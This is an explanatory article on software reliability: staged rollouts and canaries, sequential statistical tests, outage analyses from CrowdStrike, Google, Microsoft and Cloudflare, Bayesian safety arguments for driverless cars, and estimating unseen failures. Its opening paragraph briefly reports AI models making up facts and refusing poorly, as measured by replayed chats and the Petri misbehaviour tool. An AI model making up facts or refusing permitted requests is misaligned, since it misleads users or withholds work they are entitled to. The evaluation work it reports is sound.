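Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a grader found any problem. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

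Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the two rankings may agree because common problems, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals, largely determine both. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about the rarer and more serious failures that Petri's developers wanted to find. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high.

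## What releasing in stages adds

Unlike replay and shadow testing, a staged rollout lets the new version do real work, at first for only a few users. The new version handles more inputs before full release, so a failure has more chances to appear, and one that does appear harms fewer people.

### One schedule, stage by stage

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day. Its engineers send 1% of requests to a new version, then 10%, then 50%, for a day each. The new version handles 10,000 requests on the first day, 100,000 on the second and 500,000 on the third, or 610,000 in total. If triggers arrive at random, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance of at least one failure:

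| Failure rate | 1% stage | 10% stage | 50% stage | Any time before full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 6% |

Under this schedule, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly appear before full release. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has a 54% chance of not appearing until full release, when it will happen about once a day. Most of the chance of seeing it earlier comes from the third day, when half of all requests are already at risk.

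Shadow testing can run more inputs than a canary. If the engineers shadowed all traffic for the same three days, they would run three million inputs and have a 95% chance of triggering the 1-in-a-million failure at least once. A canary is more useful for failures that a shadow test can't trigger, such as the double payment that happens only when a real bank is slow to reply.

### How stages limit the damage

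Suppose a fault spoils one request in 100, and the engineers need an hour to notice it and return to the old version. In that hour, the fault would spoil about 417 requests after a full release, but about four in the 1% stage.

Releasing in stages helps much less when a fault causes one request in a million to fail. The first failure harms one person whether it happens in the canary or after full release, and a second failure is unlikely within the hour.

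But sometimes a single request does a lot of damage. Suppose one request in a million crashes every machine that runs the new version. The 10% stage is a weak test for this fault, because it has only a 10% chance of receiving such a request. If the stage does receive one, though, the request takes down a tenth of the service instead of all of it.

Engineers can keep some of this protection after the rollout by leaving a few machines on the old version. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a similar precaution at Microsoft. Azure Front Door, a service that carries web traffic for Microsoft's customers, had two outages in October 2025. Microsoft then moved some of its own critical services onto a separate copy that runs on day-old configuration. If a new configuration brings down the main copy within a day, the separate copy should keep working, even if no test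 included the trigger.

This works only if the groups are truly separate. A canary that writes bad records to a shared database can harm users who are still on the old version.

### Longer stages and the cost of waiting

The engineers can improve their chance of seeing the 1-in-a-million failure by extending the stages:

| Schedule | Total days | Requests on the new version | Chance of at least one failure |
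|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% and 50%, for a day each | 3 | 610,000 | 46% |
| 1% and 10% for a day each, then 50% for six days | 8 | 3.1 million | 96% |
| 1%, 10% and 50%, for a week each | 21 | 4.3 million | 99% |
| 1% throughout | 300 | 3 million | 95% |

Small stages collect inputs very slowly. In the three-week schedule, the whole week at 1% adds only 70,000 requests, fewer than the service receives in two hours.

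Longer stages also help with failures that take time to develop. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that monitors rollouts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Most catastrophic problems appeared within an hour of a rollout, but others took much longer, often because only a particular kind of use triggered them, such as opening a certain folder. In one case, an update to networking software skipped one version of the hardware, and machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours later. The problem was still in the canary then, so Microsoft caught it before it reached the main service.

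A slower release does harm if the new version is better than the old one. Suppose the new version fixes a bug that spoils one request in 10,000 but has a new fault that spoils one in a million. The old version still handles 16.7 million requests during the three-week schedule and spoils about 1,670 of them, compared with about 240 during the three-day schedule. Moving a request to the new version is 100 times as likely to prevent an old failure as to cause a new one. The delay is worthwhile only if a new failure is far more harmful than an old one, or if the engineers are likely to find and fix the new fault during the extra time.

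Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured a drawback of this kind for models that make predictions from changing data. Their system retrains the model when its predictions get worse, then puts the new model through a two-stage canary. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams tested, presumably because the old model kept making outdated predictions while the new one was being tested. But their measure gives every wrong prediction the same weight, so it would miss the value of preventing one disastrous mistake.

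Some changes are also urgent. Azure Front Door's customers expect a change to their settings, such as a new security rule, to take effect worldwide within five to ten minutes. After the October outages, Microsoft added stages and longer waits between them, which raised the time to about 45 minutes. CrowdStrike uses its detection patterns to respond quickly to new attacks, so a day's delay would leave customers exposed to those attacks.

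### Comparing the canary with a control group

Engineers can judge a stage better by comparing its errors with those of a control group on the old version than with yesterday's errors. Traffic changes with the hour and the day of the week, and those changes affect both groups at the same time. Other releases can still distort the comparison. At the time of the Gandalf study, Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day, so a rise in errors could come from any of them.

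The engineers also have to decide whether a difference between the groups is real. They often use an ordinary significance test, set to give a false alarm about 5% of the time when the two versions are equally good.

But canary data keeps arriving, and engineers who want to stop a bad release quickly are tempted to repeat the test every few minutes. Repeated checking makes such a test unreliable, as it does the zero-failure bound. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and ran tests after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave 64 and 57 false alarms, whereas each would have given about five if used once per canary.

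Their own sequential test gave none. It lets engineers check after every measurement while keeping the chance of a false alarm within the limit they chose. Suppose the measurement is how long a film takes to start after a viewer presses play. For each version, the test estimates the share of films that start within one second, within two seconds and so on, which gives a curve. It draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. The bands narrow as data arrives, and the test raises an alarm as soon as there is any point where they don't overlap.

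An ordinary band is reliable only at one sample size, chosen in advance. After n measurements, it extends above and below the curve by

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

where α is the accepted chance that the band misses the true curve. The sequential band has to be reliable at every sample size at once, so it is wider:

0.85 × √((ln(ln(en)) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

Here e is about 2.718. With 1,000 measurements and α at 5%, the ordinary band extends 4.3 percentage points each way and the sequential band extends 8.7. Engineers need about four times as much data to make the sequential band as narrow as the ordinary one, but they can stop as soon as a large problem appears.

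The test compares whole curves because an average can miss a problem. If a new version makes films start slightly faster for most viewers but much slower for a few with bad connections, the average may not change. Engineers can also end the test when the bands show that any difference is too small to matter.

In one real canary at Netflix, the test detected a small increase in starting time after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

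Both problems affected many viewers. By the formula above, if a fault badly delayed one film in 1,000, the bands would separate only after about 34 million measurements from each version. Netflix also compares how often events such as errors occur, but Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow when events are rare, for example on a device that few people use.

### Health checks at Meta and Microsoft

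Each of Meta's automatic release checks combines a measurement, a limit and a list of the stages where it applies. New services start with standard checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors. KL and colleagues found that most teams never changed these standard checks.

KL and colleagues give the example of a check that fails a release if more than 1% of requests cause an error. If the normal error rate were 0.1%, a new fault could cause errors in almost one request in 110 and still pass. A comparison with a control group can detect smaller changes. However, some checks skip the smallest canaries because they provide too little data for a conclusion.

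Meta measures the quality of its checks by their precision, the share of alarms that are real, and their recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Every day, a program compares the checks' results with what happened afterwards. For example, if engineers released the same change again after the system had rolled it back, that suggests the alarm was false.

Over a year, Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failed checks and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. Since they reviewed failed checks, the 2.7% appears to be the share of alarms that were false, which would mean a precision of about 97%. The 2.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the false alarm rate f.

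KL and colleagues don't report overall recall, although Meta estimates it for each check. This makes the improvement in precision hard to interpret, because a team can reduce false alarms by loosening a check until it misses real problems. Meta tries to prevent this by letting teams run a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see how many known incidents it would have caught. This test can't include failures that nobody noticed.

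Li, Cheng and colleagues do report recall for Gandalf, the system that stops suspicious updates to Azure. Over eight months in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that run customers' programs. They give its precision as 92.4%, and they give its recall as 100% because no bad update caused a serious outage. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the updates it judged suspicious before they reached the main service.

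A recall of 100% here means that no missed fault had caused a serious outage by the time the study ended. A study that ended in October 2026 would have counted the rollout that led to Microsoft's November outage as a success.

Li, Cheng and colleagues report that Gandalf had a recall of 99.8% on a second group of updates, those to the services that manage Azure. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore detected 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of 95% by the usual definition. The reported 99.8% is close to the share of approved updates that had no problem, which is bound to be high when most updates are sound.

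### What CrowdStrike and Google released all at once

Stages protect only against the changes that go through them. CrowdStrike and Google had staged their code, but not the data that triggered their outages.

CrowdStrike could probably have prevented most of the damage by releasing the data in stages. A computer that received the new detection pattern crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs. The failure was extremely rare before the pattern arrived but almost certain afterwards, so releasing it to a hundred machines would have revealed the problem. The first group would still have needed to be small, because 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed is 85,000.

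CrowdStrike reached the same conclusion. It now sends each pattern to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step, and customers can choose when to receive new patterns. A crashed computer can't report its own failure, so the system that judges each stage has to treat missing reports as a possible sign of trouble. Meta's checks can include a rule for missing data for this reason.

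If Google had copied the blank policy record to one region first, that region would have crashed while the others kept working. The engineers found the cause within ten minutes, so waiting an hour between regions would probably have given them enough time to stop the record from spreading.

Google has promised to spread such data gradually in future. Congdon (2025), a software engineer who analysed the incident report, considers this the most important of Google's remedies. Hochstein (2025), a writer on software failures, asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* what new problems the gradual approach might cause. For example, two regions could apply different quotas to the same customer while a change was spreading.

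### Would a feature flag have caught Google's fault?

A feature flag separates installing new code from using it, so each step can have its own stages and checks. Google usually turns a flag on region by region and project by project, starting with internal projects.

Google wrote in the incident report, which Ventrata reproduces, that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, when the fault caused no trouble in production for two weeks.

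Whether a flag would have exposed the fault depends on what the engineers would have done after turning it on. They would have seen the crash if they had tested the feature by creating a policy record with blank fields in an internal project. Ordinary traffic would not have triggered it, so if they had only watched that, they could have enabled the feature everywhere before the blank record arrived. A flag would also have limited the damage if only a few projects had been using the new check on the day of the outage. Google's statement is plausible, but its report doesn't describe the test that would have exposed the fault.

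Google had an emergency switch for the new code, but it wasn't ready until about 25 minutes into the outage. Congdon concludes that such switches are necessary but can't replace introducing new code gradually. He adds that some changes are hard to put behind a flag, such as a large reorganisation of code with no single place to put the switch.

Flags and switches can cause failures too. Google Cloud (2025) reports that on 19 May 2025, a configuration change turned off a feature flag by mistake and disrupted its computing service for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a change that engineers were releasing gradually. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so they turned the tool off with a killswitch. That second change reached every server within seconds and triggered the old fault. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted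 about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

The remedy is to release settings in stages as well. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and automatically reverses them if it detects a problem. It can handle both data files and the kind of switch that caused the December outage. Cloudflare expects that the faulty data file that caused another outage, in November 2025, would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before Snapstone stopped it.

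For one of its systems, Cloudflare updates customers on the free plan first. This protects the most important customers, but it means the first group isn't a random sample. If a fault needs a setting that only paying customers use, the free stage won't trigger it, no matter how long that stage lasts.

### Failures that strike every machine at once

Azure Front Door's outage of 29 October 2025 happened even though Microsoft had released the configuration change that caused it in stages. Each server loaded the new configuration and reported success, and the change moved on to the next stage. The servers deleted the old configuration later, in a background task, and a fault in that task crashed them. By then the change had passed every health check and been deployed worldwide. It had also replaced the copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies, because the system updated that copy after every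 successful rollout.

Microsoft lengthened the stages, which gave a delayed crash more time to appear. It also removed the delay by making servers finish all the processing before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues expect the second change to reveal any problem of this kind within ten seconds at each stage. When engineers know what causes a delay, shortening it is usually better than lengthening the stages.

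Some triggers depend on how long a machine has been running, and releasing in stages can give warning of these because the first group starts earlier. If a fault crashes each machine 248 days after an update and the rollout took three days, the first group will crash three days before the last. There is no such warning if all the machines restart together, as when a crew switches on all the control units of a Boeing 787 at once.

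Releasing in stages gives no early warning of a failure triggered by a calendar date. Suppose the new version can't read dates after 31 December. Every machine running it will fail at midnight, whether it joined the rollout in June or November. Extending the canary past that midnight would expose the fault, but it might take months. Engineers can instead set a test machine's clock forward. They can also leave some machines on the old version, which helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

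### Harm too severe for a canary

A canary limits how many people a failure harms, but some failures are unacceptable even once. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a staged rollout in which engineers choose the largest total loss they will accept and how small the chance of exceeding it must be. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to find the largest group that can receive the new version within those limits. If the limits are too strict for a group of any size, it assigns nobody to the new version.

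The algorithm estimates the risk from the average and spread of past results, together with the engineers' initial assumptions. This works well for losses that build up from many small effects, such as a slight fall in sales. A disaster that has not yet happened doesn't appear in those results, so the engineers would have to include it in their assumptions. Li, Mao and Bojinov also assume that giving the new version to one user doesn't affect anyone else.

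If one failure would use up the whole budget, the engineers need strong evidence before the canary begins. Suppose they want at most a 1% chance of any failure in a canary of 10,000 requests. The failure rate must then be no higher than about one in a million. To show this at 95% confidence, they need to run about three million inputs without a failure, in tests where a failure would do no harm. The canary would add only 0.3% to that number. It might still reveal other problems, but it would be a poor way to look for such a rare failure.

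Another option is to load each change first on a copy that serves no customers. After its October outages, Microsoft planned to add a program called the Food Taster to every Azure Front Door server. It loads each new configuration before the programs that handle customer traffic do. If the configuration crashes the Food Taster, the other programs keep using the old one. Because the Food Taster receives no customer traffic, it can't reveal a fault that also needs an unusual customer request.

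## What a long record of success says about the next run

Suppose the new mail filter has labelled a million messages drawn at random from a firm's mail, and a perfect grader has found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most three in a million. But its users care about the chance that this filter will get through tomorrow's mail without a mistake, and the 95% isn't that chance.

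The engineers can calculate that chance with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which is how likely they consider each possible failure rate before the test. After the test, they give more weight to the failure rates that make its result likely and less to the others.

### An even chance of a failure

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance of n successes in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m successes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more runs will succeed once n have succeeded. The chance of at least one failure in those m runs is therefore

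m / (n + m + 1)

For a single run, this is 1/(n + 2). After a million successes, the next message has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, but the next 100,000 messages have a 9% chance of including a failure, and the next million have a 50% chance.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program that has run for a long time without failing has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again. Engineers who need to be confident about the next ten years therefore can't rely on one year without failures, unless they already had strong reasons to trust the program.

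A success rate alone doesn't show how long the record is. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, studied programs that learn to land a simulated aircraft. They point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 are both a 100% success rate. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next landing is unsafe is 1 in 12 after ten safe landings and 1 in 202 after 200. Their method approves a program if it is very probably reliable enough, rejects it if it very probably isn't, and otherwise requires more landings.

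All these figures depend on the prior. The next table shows how four different priors change the forecast after the filter has handled a million messages correctly:

| Belief before the test | Chance that the next message causes a failure | Chance of a failure in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1 | 1 in 2 million | 29% |
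| 50% chance of no faults; otherwise every failure rate is equally likely | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 million |
| 50% chance of no faults; otherwise the failure rate is 1 in a million | 1 in 3.7 million | 17% |

In the last two rows, the engineers start out equally confident that the filter has no faults, and they see the same test result. But their forecasts for the next million messages differ by a factor of 340,000, because they disagree about how often a faulty filter would fail. If a faulty filter would probably fail often, a million successes practically prove that this one has no faults. If it would fail only once in a million messages, a faulty filter could easily have passed the test.

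### Assuming the least favourable prior

Engineers may have good reasons to think that a filter has an even chance of being free of faults, but they seldom know how often it would fail if it had a fault. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to state only the beliefs they can defend. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic forecast.

For the filter, the least favourable prior puts the other 50% on a failure rate of about 0.88 in a million. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would probably not cause one in the next million messages. With this prior, the chance of a failure in the next million is 17.2%, which is an upper limit for anyone who accepts the 50% belief.

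Much of the work on this method concerns driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

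In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how prior knowledge would change this figure. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior assigns a 90% probability to the car being exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and 10% to it being barely worse.

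The assessor then starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The number of miles without a death that this takes is

n = ln(factor) / (p − ε)

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a rate 100 times lower. The result is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

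The saving comes almost entirely from the prior belief. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone is weak evidence. The case for safety therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being 90% confident in advance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, which monitors the car's machine-learning software and can bring the car to a safe stop, could provide part of the justification. Engineers can check a simple system with established methods that don't work well on machine learning.

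Conservative inference requires much more evidence after a failure. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet that has had 43 deaths and whose owner wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The classical method RAND used requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method with the 90% belief requires 79 billion.

### Letting each safe period justify a larger one

Companies often begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how quickly a company can expand.

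In their basic method, the assessor states one belief, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. The assessor also chooses how confident they want to be that the next period will pass without one. Conservative inference then gives a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation for which they can be that confident. The horizon is a multiple of the accident-free operation so far, as these figures from Bishop and colleagues show:

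| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who is 92% sure that a vehicle has no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that it will drive safely for five times as long as its record. To be 95% confident about a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor would have to be almost 95% sure before the vehicle had driven at all, because such a short record adds very little confidence about a period that long.

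The horizon is measured in total operation across the fleet, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the fleet stays the same size and the multiple is five, two months without an accident justify ten more months of operation. With the same multiple, if the company adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, a year without an accident justifies only about another year and a half.

Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. On the day it starts to expand, the horizon falls from ten years to about ten months. Adding only three vehicles a month during the first year of expansion would keep the horizon above 15 months.

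The same calculation works for a staged rollout. If the service in the previous section handles 610,000 requests correctly before full release, engineers with a 92% prior belief can be 95% confident that it will handle the next three million correctly, which is about three days of full traffic.

This method accepts some risk from the beginning. Before the first trip there is no record to extend, so the company relies entirely on its prior belief. If that belief is 92%, the chance of an eventual accident could be as high as 8%.

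A faulty vehicle can also pass the small early steps and then fail during a large one. Suppose a vehicle has a fault that causes an accident once in a million trips, and the company raises the total number of trips sixfold after each period without an accident. The total goes from 1,000 trips to 6,000, then 36,000, then 216,000. The vehicle has an 81% chance of getting that far without an accident. The next step adds 1.08 million trips, with a 66% chance of at least one accident. Other people on the road, who had no part in choosing the prior, share this risk.

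Bishop and colleagues expect the method to work best for vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. An assessor might reasonably believe that such a vehicle has no dangerous faults, and its owner can avoid changing it. Ordinary driverless cars are too complex for that belief, so Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to their early trials, in which a very low failure rate has almost the same effect as no faults. A single accident removes all the confidence gained, because it disproves the belief that the calculation depends on.

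### A new version or a new place

A record of success describes how one version of the software performed in the places where it ran. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of that record an assessor can still use when the company changes the software or starts operating in another city.

In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. The assessor had the 90% prior belief about A, so this is just enough to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then produces version B, which the assessor thinks is probably no worse than A. The number of further miles that B needs depends on how probable the assessor thinks this is:

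| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles that B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last row seems paradoxical because B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though the assessor has a favourable opinion of B and a clean record for A.

The assessor's 20% doubt explains this. Under the least favourable prior, that doubt is assigned to the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is slightly worse than a human driver. An almost perfect car would certainly have driven 69 million miles without a death, so A's record does not reduce the doubt. Past a certain point, more miles without a death for A increase the number that B needs, because they make it more plausible that A is almost perfect and B is not.

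The assessor also had a direct reason to trust A, the 90% belief that it was 100 times safer than a human, but has stated no such belief about B. With equally good evidence about B's own design, the assessor could ignore A's record and require only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues warn that discarding evidence may be unwise, but they think it is useful to compare the results with and without it. A company that updates its cars every few weeks will rarely drive 170 million miles between updates, so it has to justify each new version mainly with direct evidence about that version.

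*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses direct beliefs about both the old and the new conditions. In its example, a car drives in one city, first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. Dangerous combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14% of situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations in each season, and 90% confident that the warmer season is no more dangerous than the colder one.

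In this example, a record of 1,000 winter situations without a failure is worth about as much as 120 summer ones. The benefit also levels off, because once the record has removed most of the doubt about winter, the assessor still doesn't know whether summer might be worse in some way they have not considered, which more winter driving can't resolve.

### What a record leaves out

A log may record every failure without recording its type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem for a safety monitor that either lets a driverless car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

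As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, a log that doesn't record types of mistake is as good as a detailed one. After one mistake, the difference can be enormous. In one example, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it made a mistake needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain their earlier confidence, while one who also knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion.

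An assessor with a more detailed log needs more testing here because the extra detail allows a worse interpretation. Suppose the log shows that the mistake was a missed danger. A good monitor's rare mistakes might almost all be needless interventions, in which case even one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, their worst-case confidence in this monitor falls to zero, and no number of later successes will restore it. An assessor with the less detailed log never considers these possibilities, so their calculation can be too optimistic even though their method is cautious.

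Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the monitor's decisions are independent. As successes accumulate, worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero.

This happens because a very long clean record can be a sign that the monitor has met only easy conditions. If a monitor fails independently on 1 decision in 10,000, its chance of making a million correct decisions in a row is less than one in a trillion trillion. A long stretch of easy conditions would explain such a run much better, and the monitor may still be a bad one. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that success makes a monitor more likely to fail. The assessor should, however, find out whether conditions varied before relying on the length of the record.

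### How often something new turns up

Engineers can learn something about conditions they haven't seen by counting the ones they have seen only once. Suppose they sort the million messages into kinds by language, file format and sending program. Most kinds occur thousands of times, but 40 occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message will be of a kind not yet seen is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of messages:

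40 / 1,000,000 = 4 in 100,000

This works because the next message to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the million and set aside. The chance that none of the others is of the same kind as the one set aside is exactly 40 in a million, because only 40 messages are the sole examples of their kind.

So if the firm receives 100,000 messages a day, about four of tomorrow's messages will be of kinds the test didn't include. The filter may handle all four correctly, but its million successes provide no direct evidence about them.

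*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to the inputs that a fuzzer generates. Ecologists use similar methods to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. In software, a "species" can be a path, a particular sequence of steps that the program under test carries out. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains that if engineers count any input that reveals an error as its own species, and no errors have appeared, the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal one.

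Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so about one input in 142,000 should have revealed a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide. It fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, which wrongly suggested that discoveries were becoming more frequent.

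Estimating how many paths remain is harder than estimating how often a new one will appear. Böhme estimated the number remaining by dividing the square of the number of paths seen once by twice the number seen twice. After 12 hours, 70 paths had been seen twice, which gave an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found only 448 more and had caused no crashes, and the estimate of those remaining had fallen to 16.

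The Good–Turing estimate applies only to inputs from the same source as those already counted. Many file formats begin with a fixed code, and a fuzzer that never produces the right code may never get past a program's first check. It will trigger the same few paths repeatedly, so the estimate will be close to zero. That is correct for the fuzzer's next input, but when a user opens a valid file, the program will take a path that the fuzzer never reached. Similarly, no count of CrowdStrike's earlier detection patterns could have shown how likely an engineer was to write one with a specific value in field 21.

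The inputs also need to be independent. Fuzzers often break this rule by choosing new inputs that resemble their most productive earlier ones, although Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well in tests on six programs. Tests are also not independent when one changes the program's internal state and so affects the next. Böhme suggests restoring the same state before each test. This makes the statistics valid, but it would hide a fault like the Patriot's, which appeared only after the system had run for many hours.

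Finally, the engineers have to sort the inputs into kinds that separate failures from successes. If they sort messages only by length, they will soon have seen every kind, and the estimate will fall to zero while the filter is still deleting messages that contain the rare letter.

### Driverless cars after 270 million miles

When Zhao and colleagues published their study in 2020, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock had estimated. Waymo analyzed those miles itself and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

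This is good evidence about injury crashes, which are common enough for a record of that length to include many. It doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, which was about deaths. Their figure assumes that no deaths occur and that the death rate stays the same, but Waymo changed its software and expanded to new places over the course of its record.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

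The incident is consistent with the safety record. A count of injury crashes leaves out incidents in which a car drives into a closure and hurts nobody, however dangerous they were. An average over all miles can also hide a high failure rate in one unusual situation, as the mail filter's monthly average hid its failures on the day the firm sent out invoices.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divide driving into separate conditions. Their model distinguishes intersections from the roads between them, fast driving from slow, and braking for a hazard from ordinary driving. It can then estimate the accident risk in each condition.

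Several cars entered the closure. Their mistakes were probably no more independent than requests from a single customer, because cars running the same software are likely to misread the barriers in the same way.

If Waymo changes its software and asks to return to California's freeways, regulators will face the problem that Zhao and colleagues described. They will have a long record from earlier versions, much less evidence about the new version, and no certainty that it is at least as safe in every situation.

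## Finding and estimating rare failures without waiting for them to occur

If a failure occurs once in ten million inputs, a random test needs about 30 million inputs for a 95% chance of including it. Even OpenAI's replays are far smaller than that. With additional information, engineers can find such failures or estimate their rate with fewer inputs. If they know what might trigger a failure, they can create that condition in a test. If they can measure how close each successful run came to failing, they can extrapolate from the closest ones to estimate how often failures occur. And if they can make failures more common by a known factor, they can measure the higher failure rate and divide it by that factor.

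### Creating each condition on purpose

The CrowdStrike bug caused a crash only when a detection pattern had a specific value in its 21st field, and for months no live pattern had one. After the outage, CrowdStrike wrote automated tests that put a specific value in each field of every template. The faulty template needs 21 of these tests, and the last would almost certainly have crashed the test machine.

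The company can also now detect the fault without running the sensor. Its build tools compare the number of fields a template defines with the number of values the code supplies. When engineers first ran this check, they found no mismatches in other templates.

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how often the condition occurs in real use. Suppose the mail filter accepts 150,000 different characters. The engineers take a message they know is wanted, insert one character at the start, and check that the filter still labels it as wanted. With 150,000 such tests they can try every character, including the rare letter. If only one message in 100 million at their firm would trigger the failure, they would need 300 million random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it.

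A test like this can prove that a fault exists, but it can't show how often users will encounter it. To estimate that, the engineers multiply the frequency of the condition by the chance of a failure when the condition occurs. They can often find the frequency without much computing, since searching ten years of old mail for messages that contain a particular letter takes far less than running a new filter on all of it.

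Testing conditions one at a time misses faults that occur only when several conditions combine. Testing 20 conditions individually takes 20 tests, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 required an unusual mix of traffic and a shortage of capacity at the same time, so engineers who tested each separately could have missed the fault.

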